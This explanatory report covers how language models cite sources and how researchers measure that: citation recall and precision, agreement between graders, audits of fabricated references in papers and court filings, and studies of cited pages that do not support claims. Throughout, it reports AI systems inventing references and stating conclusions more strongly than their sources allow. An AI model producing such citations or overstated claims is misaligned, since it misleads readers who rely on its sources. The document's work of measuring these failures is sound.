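# Reliability of language models in citing and reasoning from sources

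## The steps from source to conclusion, and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants, AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which compile long reports from many documents, all run on these models, and many of them cite sources. A citation links a claim (one checkable statement in the answer) to a document or passage offered as support. A good citation lets readers check the claim without having to trust the model, but citations go wrong in several largely unrelated ways.

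Research on the problem is recent and scattered. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Across the papers, the terms "citation," "attribution" and "quotation" often refer to much the same task. The papers use 300 different metrics in total, and only two of the 19 evaluation frameworks in the survey appear in more than one study. Percentages from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

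Bad citations do the most damage when the reader cannot open the source. This can happen in debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. In some experiments, the debaters can read a long text, but the judge sees only the parts they choose to quote.

### The chain of steps

For a conclusion to rest properly on its sources, all of the following have to hold.

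| Step | What has to hold | Usual way of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | The reference matches a real work | Look up the title and authors in a bibliographic database |
| Retrieval | The relevant document reaches the model | Count how many of the known relevant documents appear among the top search results |
| Reproduction | A quotation has the words of the source | Compare the two strings of text |
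| Support | The cited text alone is enough to establish the claim | Ask a person, an entailment model or a general language model |
| Whole reading | The claim fits the rest of the document and the limits of the study | Compare the claim with the full document |
| Origin | The answer came from the document and not from memory | Remove or alter the document and see whether the answer changes |
| Weighing | The conclusion reflects all the evidence at hand | Supply a set of documents whose balance the experimenter knows |

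An answer can quote a real source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as in this invented example. Someone asks whether green tea lowers blood pressure. The model answers that it does, citing a 2019 trial by Marsh and Osei and quoting the trial report: "systolic pressure fell by four points in the tea group". The trial exists, the search tool found it, and the quotation is exact and fully supports the claim that pressure fell among the tea drinkers. But the next sentence of the report says that pressure also fell by four points in the group that drank hot water, so the trial found no effect of tea.

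Even if the trial had found an effect, the model might have written the same reply with the report deleted from its input, because the idea was common in its training data. In that case, the citation would not show where the answer came from. Or the search might have also returned four larger trials that found no effect. A reply that mentioned only Marsh and Osei would then mislead its reader, even though each citation in it was sound.

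Other researchers divide the chain into fewer steps. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, scores citations on existence, fidelity and applicability. It includes applicability because a real and correctly reported statute may still not govern the case. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, treat whether a reference exists and whether it supports a claim as separate problems, so a tool that catches invented references does not show that the real ones support their claims.

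### Answering from memory and answering from documents

Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. The model keeps the weights but not the documents, so an answer from memory draws on the weights alone. They may well encode the fact the user wants, but they hold no dependable record of where that fact appeared. When asked for a source, the model produces a string of words that looks like a reference. If its title matches no existing work, it is a fabricated reference.

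In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program compares the question with a collection of documents and places the best matches in the model's input, each under a label. The model then uses these matches to write its answer and cites them by label. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used 100-word passages, typically five at a time. Because the labels point to real documents, retrieval mostly resolves the problem of citing sources that don't exist, and the main concern becomes whether the sources support the claims.

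A model can also write the answer first and look for supporting passages afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested both orders on a set of factual questions, using the ChatGPT of early 2023. The answers were about equally correct, scoring 40.4 when the model had the passages before it wrote and 38.3 when it wrote from memory. However, the passages fully supported 73.6% of the claims in the first case and 26.7% in the second. The exact figures will have changed with newer models, but the comparison shows that a model can be right about a fact without providing a source that supports it.

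Most work relies on retrieval. Schreieder and colleagues counted 126 approaches that bring in outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training. In *CitePretrain*, an example of the second kind, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to name the title of the training document behind a fact, and allowed only titles from a fixed list as output. This rule prevents fabricated references but not wrong ones. Training the models to link facts and titles in both directions raised citation precision (defined below) by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only appending each title to its document.

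### Support and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support. A cited passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The claim must first make sense on its own. If a chatbot says "he was 25 years old", the grader (the person or model scoring the output) must restore the missing parts to get "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out".

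The test allows small inferences. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the release supports the claim about his age, even though it never states the age. A harder case from the same paper is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, cited to a passage that lists the three running times separately. The grader has to add them up and know that these three films are the whole trilogy. Even careful graders can differ on how much background knowledge the test allows, which causes some of the disagreement between them.

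A passage fully supports a claim if it establishes everything in the claim, partially supports it if it establishes only some of it, and does not support it if it establishes none of it. It contradicts the claim if it says the opposite. Many evaluations use only three labels for these four cases. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) puts pages that wholly contradict a claim under "no support", together with irrelevant pages. The combined label hides the difference between a bad citation and evidence that the claim may be false.

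None of this shows whether the claim is true. If Marsh and Osei had miscalculated the fall in blood pressure, a claim that repeated their figure would be fully supported but false. Citing their trial for the claim that Paris is the capital of France would leave a true claim unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their framework and held that source quality must be assessed separately.

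### Citation recall and citation precision

Two ratios summarise how well the citations in an answer support its claims. Liu and colleagues defined them for search engines as follows:

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer has five claims and six citations. Citation A fully supports claim 1. Claim 2 cites B and C, which each support half of it and together support it fully. D fully supports claim 3, while E, also cited for claim 3, is irrelevant to it. Claim 4 cites only F, which does not support it. Claim 5 has no citation. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations (A, B, C and D) support their claim, so precision is 67%.

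The two ratios detect opposite faults. A model that cited the entire web after every sentence would score high on recall and very low on precision, while a model that made twenty claims and attached one good citation would score high on precision and low on recall. Neither ratio measures whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect scores on both.

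Definitions also differ in how they treat partial support. Liu and colleagues count both B and C because together they establish the claim and neither does alone. They would not count F even if it supported half of claim 4, because the claim as a whole would still lack full support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that would count F in full in that case. The benchmark also gives half credit, on the grader's judgment alone, when only a source's title is available.

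The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation exercise backed by the US standards institute NIST, would give F half a point. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) explains that graders award 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and that they read only the first citation of each sentence to save labour. In the original example, with F again giving no support, A, B, D and F would earn a total of 2.5 points. The same answer would then have a precision of 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%, and a recall of 2.5 out of 5, or 50%.

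### Three kinds of grading

String matching compares characters and needs no judgement. It suits checks of existence and reproduction. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of machine-written bibliography entries, exact or lightly normalised matching settled 94.1% of the fields. String matching is of little use for checking support, because most claims paraphrase their source.

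Researchers often measure support using entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true, and an entailment model is a program that classifies pairs of texts by this relation. Gao and colleagues used one that answers only yes or no, so it cannot register partial support. To compute recall, they joined all the passages cited for a claim and checked whether the joined text entails it. To compute precision, they counted a citation as irrelevant if it does not entail the claim by itself and the remaining citations do. In the example above, E fails this test because D is enough without it, while B passes because C alone is not enough. Gao and colleagues also had people grade citations and report that the automatic scores correlated strongly with the human judgements.

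A model grader is a general language model that receives the claim, the passage and the label definitions, and returns a label. Most recent evaluations use a model grader, which can distinguish several levels of support. Its labels are reliable only to the extent that they match those of careful people, and researchers usually report this agreement as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement between two graders minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

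*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage on the three-level scale and agreed on 56% of them. Given how often each side used each label, chance would produce about 34% agreement, which puts kappa at roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, against 35% for the assessors. On other topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement was 72%, which suggests that seeing a label sways people towards it.

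Mistakes by the human assessors explain some of their disagreements with GPT-4o, so the disagreements alone don't show that GPT-4o was too lenient. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-read 537 of the disputed pairs. Among the pairs that the assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. Nearly every figure in this field uses human labels as the reference, and those labels contain a fair number of mistakes.

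Some later studies report much better agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) gives kappas between 0.79 and 0.88 for five classification tasks, measured against the majority vote of three people, and *LegalCiteTrust* gives 0.82. The grader in *Verified Misguidance* was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the one Thakur and colleagues used, so the improvement probably comes more from clearer categories and the majority vote than from a stronger grader. In the bibliography study, kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.84 when the researchers left out two fields, one of which the model and the human annotator had scored by different rules.

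Two graders can agree on most citations and still disagree about which ones are bad, because bad citations are usually few. Suppose that two graders each flag five citations out of 100 and have only one flag in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is only 0.16, and four of each grader's five flags are on citations that the other did not flag. Goo and colleagues found this pattern when they ran five automatic graders on the same machine-written scientific answers. The share of citations graded as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the grader. For the three graders they compared citation by citation, agreement on which ones to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

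They also tested the graders on 208 pairs of claim and passage that people had already labelled. The most lenient grader accepted 90% of the supported claims and flagged 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest flagged 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so most of the claims it flagged in the real answers were probably supported. GPT-4o was generous at TREC but strict here, accepting 46% of the supported claims. The material and instructions differed between the two tests, and a model evidently has no fixed strictness that researchers could measure once and then correct for.

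Model graders are better at ranking whole systems than at judging single citations, because errors on single citations partly cancel out over hundreds of them. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o's ranking of the competing systems correlated strongly with the assessors' ranking (Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings). Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar match a year later with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On individual questions, the model's scores still differed widely from the assessors' scores.

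## References to works that do not exist

Searching for the title usually settles whether a cited work exists, but a few cases are unclear. Nature (2026) describes a citation that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online without journal review), but the citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (the permanent identifier of an article) did not lead to the preprint. Whether this counts as a fabricated reference depends on how much a title may differ from the real one, and each study sets its own limit.

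### Why models invent references

References follow a fixed pattern of author, title, journal and year. A model writing a reference from memory fills in this pattern with words that tend to follow the ones before them. This works well for famous papers, because their authors and titles appeared together so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also correct.

A model's weights may hold no record of a paper that few others cited. They still hold much about the field, such as which surnames appear in it, which phrases are common in its titles and which journals publish it. The model therefore produces a typical surname, a title that would suit that author and a journal that would suit that title. It looks nothing up whether the reference is true or false, and it writes both equally fluently.

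*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering* for 2023. No major bibliographic database lists such an article. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) mentions a journal editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references named nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some of these references credited real scholars with articles they never wrote.

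When Xu and colleagues asked models for computer science references, the errors fitted this account. Over repeated runs, the titles the models returned most often were those of very well-known papers, while invented titles tended to change. The share of invalid references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. A model's training data contains few mentions of a very recent paper, and none if the paper appeared after training ended.

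Users can make this problem worse by asking for more references than the model can accurately recall. If a prompt asks for ten articles from the last three years, each with a DOI, and the model can recall only four, it will often invent the other six.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of citation requirements. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against three databases. Stricter requirements were associated with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Documents generated without requirements more often contained unsupported conceptual claims instead, which are harder to find because there is no title to look up.

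The study is small, with an average of nine documents per system, and "inconsistent" references can include real works with wrong details. The number of references is not clearly the cause either. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between asking for 10 references at a time and asking for 30. However, all their prompts specified a number, so they could not compare these results with prompts that left the number open.

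### How often models do it

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and in half of the runs they turned on both web search and step-by-step reasoning. They looked up every title in bibliographic databases and, if that failed, on the open web. A reference counted as invalid if the closest title they found scored below 0.9 on a scale where 1 is an exact match, so a long title could differ by a word or two and still pass. They checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with 392 of the rejections.

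Just over half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8%, GPT-5 at 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5%. The subject mattered about as much as the model. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate was 29% for research on language processing and 80% for research on digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's rate varied from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in its worst area.

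These rates come from requests for a list of thirty citations, which invite fabrication. Xu and colleagues present them as a controlled baseline, since people usually want a citation for a particular argument. Rates also vary widely in older experiments. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 with fabrication rates between 19.9% and 91.4%. The low end matches a 2025 test of GPT-4o on mental-health topics. Nair reports that 35 of the model's 176 references were fabricated, and that 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors, most often in the DOI.

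### Two audits of published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, so the published literature should contain far fewer than the models produce. Two large audits in May 2026 tried to count the ones that remain.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US archive of full-text articles. The audit covered only the 97.1 million of their 125.6 million references that carried a PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main index of medical research. For each reference, a program retrieved the article with that number and compared its details with those in the citing paper. A language model then screened out differences that were only in format, and the program searched four databases for the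 remaining titles. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had its title.

This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts, and their results suggest that 91% of its flags were correct. The check could not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

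Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four archives. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They took a 10% sample of the fourth, PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. A small share of the references matched nothing.

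They did not call all of these fabricated, because some real works are missing from every database and some titles get garbled in processing. Both problems existed before chatbots. They therefore took November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline and counted only the increase since then:

Fabricated references in a month = references in that month × (share unmatched that month − share unmatched in November 2022)

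If a month has a million references, 0.5% of them match nothing, and the baseline is 0.2%, the estimate is 3,000 fabricated references. The actual calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals people cite. By August 2025, the excess over the baseline had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. For all of 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives.

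### Why the two totals differ

The results differ widely even for PubMed Central, which both audits cover. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there for August 2025 alone, evidently by scaling up from their sample. That is twice the number Topaz and colleagues found there over more than three years. The preprints in the larger audit can therefore explain only part of the gap.

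Much of the rest probably comes from the PubMed numbers. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch it only if the reference gave another article's number. An invented reference without any number was among the 23% they left out, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other material outside the index. Their filters also dropped doubtful cases at several stages. The count of 4,046 is therefore a minimum, and possibly a very low one.

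The researchers estimated the larger total, 146,932 references, from the difference between two rates, and nobody confirmed the references individually. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would therefore inflate the total. The data also stop in August 2025, so the researchers estimated the last four months of the year by extending an exponential curve.

Zhao and colleagues report in their supplement that they checked the method by hand. Students searched for 100 unmatched references from each archive, without AI tools, to see how many of the works did not exist. The estimated share fell within the margin of error in all four archives, but with a sample of 100 that margin is nearly ten percentage points either way. The matching rules were also lenient. For instance, a title passed if it was only the beginning of a longer real title, so some invented references must have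 gone undetected. For biomedical papers, the true number is probably closer to the higher estimate than to the lower one.

### Whether language models are the cause

Neither audit observed anyone using a language model. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and they also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes.

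Untraceable references existed before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper citing a 2021 conference paper that does not appear in that conference's proceedings. They also audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, checking every suspicious reference by hand. On average, 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The kinds of errors that already existed cannot explain this increase unless people became more careless or databases got worse. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of unmatched references stayed fairly level in all four archives until late 2022 and then rose.

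Paper mills are harder to rule out as a cause. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them. In another paper, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. But 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references. If mills had caused most of the rise, one would expect the fabrications to be concentrated in a few papers with many each.

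Zhao and colleagues found much the same on arXiv. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more matched nothing grew by 0.1 points. On SSRN, these shares grew by 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily affected papers were relatively more common there. Paper mills can also use language models, so evidence for one cause does not rule out the other.

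The timing of the rise fits ChatGPT's release less closely than the audits suggest. Both audits found that references to nonexistent works rose most sharply in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publication, since a journal typically takes 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. But preprints appear within days, and the rise there also came in mid-2024. A slow change in authors' habits would explain the delay in both journals and preprints. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to take references from chatbots only once chatbots could search the web, which is plausible but untested.

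Comparing papers gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate how much of the text in arXiv abstracts was written by AI. Fields with more AI-written text had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. A second detector gave a similar result. AI detectors make mistakes, and authors who use AI to write may differ in other ways from those who don't.

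The invented references also resemble what a model would produce from memory. When the names listed as authors belong to real researchers, those researchers have 69% more publications than those listed on comparable real references. This is expected if models favour names they have seen often, whereas careless typing would not favour well-known researchers. Language models are therefore very likely the main cause of the rise, though neither audit can establish what share of it they account for.

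### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv has moderators who turn away unsuitable submissions, partly with the help of software that looks for signs such as unusual bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that fabricated references made up 2.2% of their references by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were rejecting the right kind of paper, in other words, but they do not systematically audit reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions still reached the site.

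Journals also miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of the reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of the authors admitted to pasting in bibliography entries without checking them. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

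An invented reference can become harder to recognise once it appears in a bibliography. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it creates a bare record from the bibliography that mentioned it. Someone who later searches for the title may take this record as proof that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such records have become much more common since 2024, so they accepted one as evidence only if at least three papers had cited the work.

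### Invented court cases

Legal citations are as easy to imitate as academic ones. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026), the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin explains that legal citations always have the same format and that no lawyer knows every past case, so only a search can expose a false one. False citations have consequences sooner in court than in science, because the opposing side has a reason to check them.

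Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the main public record of legal cases in which AI produced false content, typically invented citations. It leaves out false citations that did not come from AI, and Charlotin himself decides whether AI was responsible. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, found 2,184 cases in the version of 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

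Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 separate AI errors in court filings. Invented citations made up 53% of the errors, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. In the American cases, 60% of the people responsible were representing themselves.

The same article counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But the pace may have slowed worldwide. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the worldwide number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and the third quarter. A cumulative total would not show this decline. It might be due to better tools or more careful lawyers, or courts might no longer write about every instance.

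### What web search has changed

A chatbot that searches the web can copy the title and address of a page it has found. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes that invented references are no longer a serious problem at his institution. In a test of literature searches built on 102 articles, researchers found no invented references in the searches they scored.

Larger tests show the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten systems cited in answer to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3%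 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent.

Of the addresses cited by the two deep research agents, 10.7% were invented, against 4.8% for the eight ordinary search systems. Almost all of that difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. The rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%, so long research reports do not have to contain a higher share of invented addresses. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect the system to check. Letting newer models test their own links brought the share of dead ones below 1%.

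Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented, which raises the rate. An invented address also doesn't necessarily mean that the work is invented, since a model can find a real article and garble its link.

Rates of 3% to 13% are much lower than the 14% to 95% that Xu and colleagues measured, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Xu and colleagues also found that turning on search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. A model with a search tool may still write part of a list from memory, particularly when asked for thirty entries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, although those rates include errors other than invented cases.

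The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so nobody has published a comparable rate for the systems of autumn 2026. The audits of published papers cannot provide one, because even a biomedical paper from early 2026 may contain references that its authors took from a chatbot many months earlier.

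## Real sources that do not support the claim

A system that searches the web mostly cites pages that exist. If such a page does not support the claim, the reader sees little sign of the error, because the link opens and the page is about the right subject. Liu and colleagues give an example from early 2023. An AI search engine, answering a question about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope, wrote that the telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet and the Pillars of Creation. It cited two pages. One was a NASA page about the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists, which is not the same as photographing one. The other was a CNN story that supported only the part about the Pillars.

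### Where support gets lost

The problem can start with the search. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match a query, but it cannot check whether a page supports the sentence that will cite it, because the model has not written that sentence yet. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a model that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The page the model cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

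Citations are even less likely to support a sentence when no page contains the answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, citations fully supported 63% of sentences answering factual questions that had a short answer in Wikipedia, and 44% of sentences answering essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

A model may cite a real page for a claim that goes further than the page does, often because it has read very little of it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the logs of two recent models that wrote 65 research reports each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cited 496 pages and opened 95 of them. It worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited. Qualifications tend to come later in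 a document than the main finding, so a model that reads only the excerpt can miss them. It can also fill the gaps from memory without indicating this in the text.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading more would help by giving both models the full text of the pages they had cited and having them write the reports again. The share of conclusions materially stronger than the pages warranted fell only from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. When the models were also told to match their claims to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. Overstated conclusions often have some support, so these figures are only indirect evidence about claims that their sources do not support. They do suggest that access to the whole page is not enough without such instructions.

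The last step is attaching the link. In the Webb example, both links come at the end of the sentence, so a reader would naturally assume they support all of it. Sometimes the answer doesn't link to the right page at all. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of the same companies' models. It found that a fair number of claims rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite, which left readers no way to find the support.

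### Two early measurements

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and 34 people graded the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The first figure counts sentences with no citation as failures, although *Verified Misguidance* describes it as the share of *cited* statements with full support. YouChat, which often cited nothing, scored 11% on this measure, while the other three engines averaged 65%.

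The best-known medical test is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford first described in a 2024 preprint and later published in *Nature Communications*. Their program writes questions based on the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It sends the questions to a chatbot, splits each answer into claims, and has GPT-4 check every claim against the sources the answer cites. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than individual physicians agreed with each other. The test was lenient, because a claim passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence.

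The preprint covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4 with web search performed best, but about 30% of its claims had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such claim. The other four models did worse, and only about 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. Those four also gave many web addresses that did not work, a problem that disappeared with search.

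If 30% of claims lack support, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim can be much higher, because an answer can contain several claims. Suppose every answer has four claims, and each has a 30% chance of lacking support, independently of the others. The chance that all four have support is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so 76% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. With ten claims per answer, 97% would.

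The observed rate, just under half, is lower than either of these. Many answers may have had only two or three claims, or unsupported claims may cluster in certain answers, leaving more of the others fully supported. In the extreme case, where every answer is either wholly supported or wholly unsupported, both rates would be 30%. GPT-4's results provide some evidence of clustering, because they depended heavily on the kind of question. Only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions were fully supported, well below its overall rate. Those questions often have no settled answer, and they come from lay people, who most need reliable sources.

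### Support from a poor source

A page can support a claim and still be weak evidence for it. If a model cites a manufacturer's website for the claim that a supplement is safe, the page may well contain that exact claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore requires that a source exist, support the claim, and be adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do with the answer.

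*Verified Misguidance* is the largest attempt to measure both problems together. It uses 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers chose communities where answering takes expertise and companies have an interest in swaying the answer, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement. Over 15 days in spring 2026, they sent all 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The prompt did not mention citations, so that each model would cite as it normally does.

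The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers' program managed to download the pages behind 63% of them and, after filtering out fragments such as bare code, left 761,495 to grade. The grader, GPT-4o mini, classified the question, the page and the relation between the page and the citing sentence. A citation could then fail in three ways:

| Failure | Example | Share of citations |
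| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | The claim is nowhere in the cited page | 30.6% |
| Suitability | A personal blog cited on a medical matter | 27.1% |
| Purpose | A promotional page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |

Fidelity is close to what other studies call support, but the threshold for failure is unusual. The grader chose among five levels: the page supports the sentence in full, the sentence omits an important qualifier, the sentence reverses the page or removes its hedging, the page is only loosely relevant, or the page supports none of the sentence. Only the last two count as failures, so a sentence that says the opposite of its source passes. This has little effect in practice, because the middle levels were rare. The paper describes the 30.6% as citations that "distort their sources", but in most of them (24.5% of all citations) the page supports none of the sentence.

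The researchers judged suitability with a table that scores each combination of ten subject areas and six kinds of publisher from 1 to 5. A forum scores 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. A panel of 100 specialists, ten for each subject, rated the combinations independently and largely agreed with the scores. The scores do not reflect the quality of the individual page, so a careful blog post by a cardiologist fails while a poor journal article passes. The 27.1% of citations that failed are therefore better treated as needing a closer look than as bad evidence. The failure rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, where the scores are strictest, and 21.1% elsewhere.

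Of all citations, 19.8% failed on suitability alone and would pass a test of support. Another 22.2% failed on fidelity alone. Only 0.42% failed in all three ways, as one would expect if the failures were unrelated. The published shares imply that about 53% of citations had at least one failure.

The models tended to fail in different ways. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of fidelity failures, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were unsuitable, and it drew nearly a third of them from blogs and social media. Only 8.0% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5 were unsuitable, and 42% came from official institutions, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. *Verified Misguidance* presents this as a trade-off that no model avoided. Models from the same provider had similar profiles, and the provider explained 96% of the variation in suitability and 88% in fidelity. The paper takes this to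 mean that the search tool matters more than the model.

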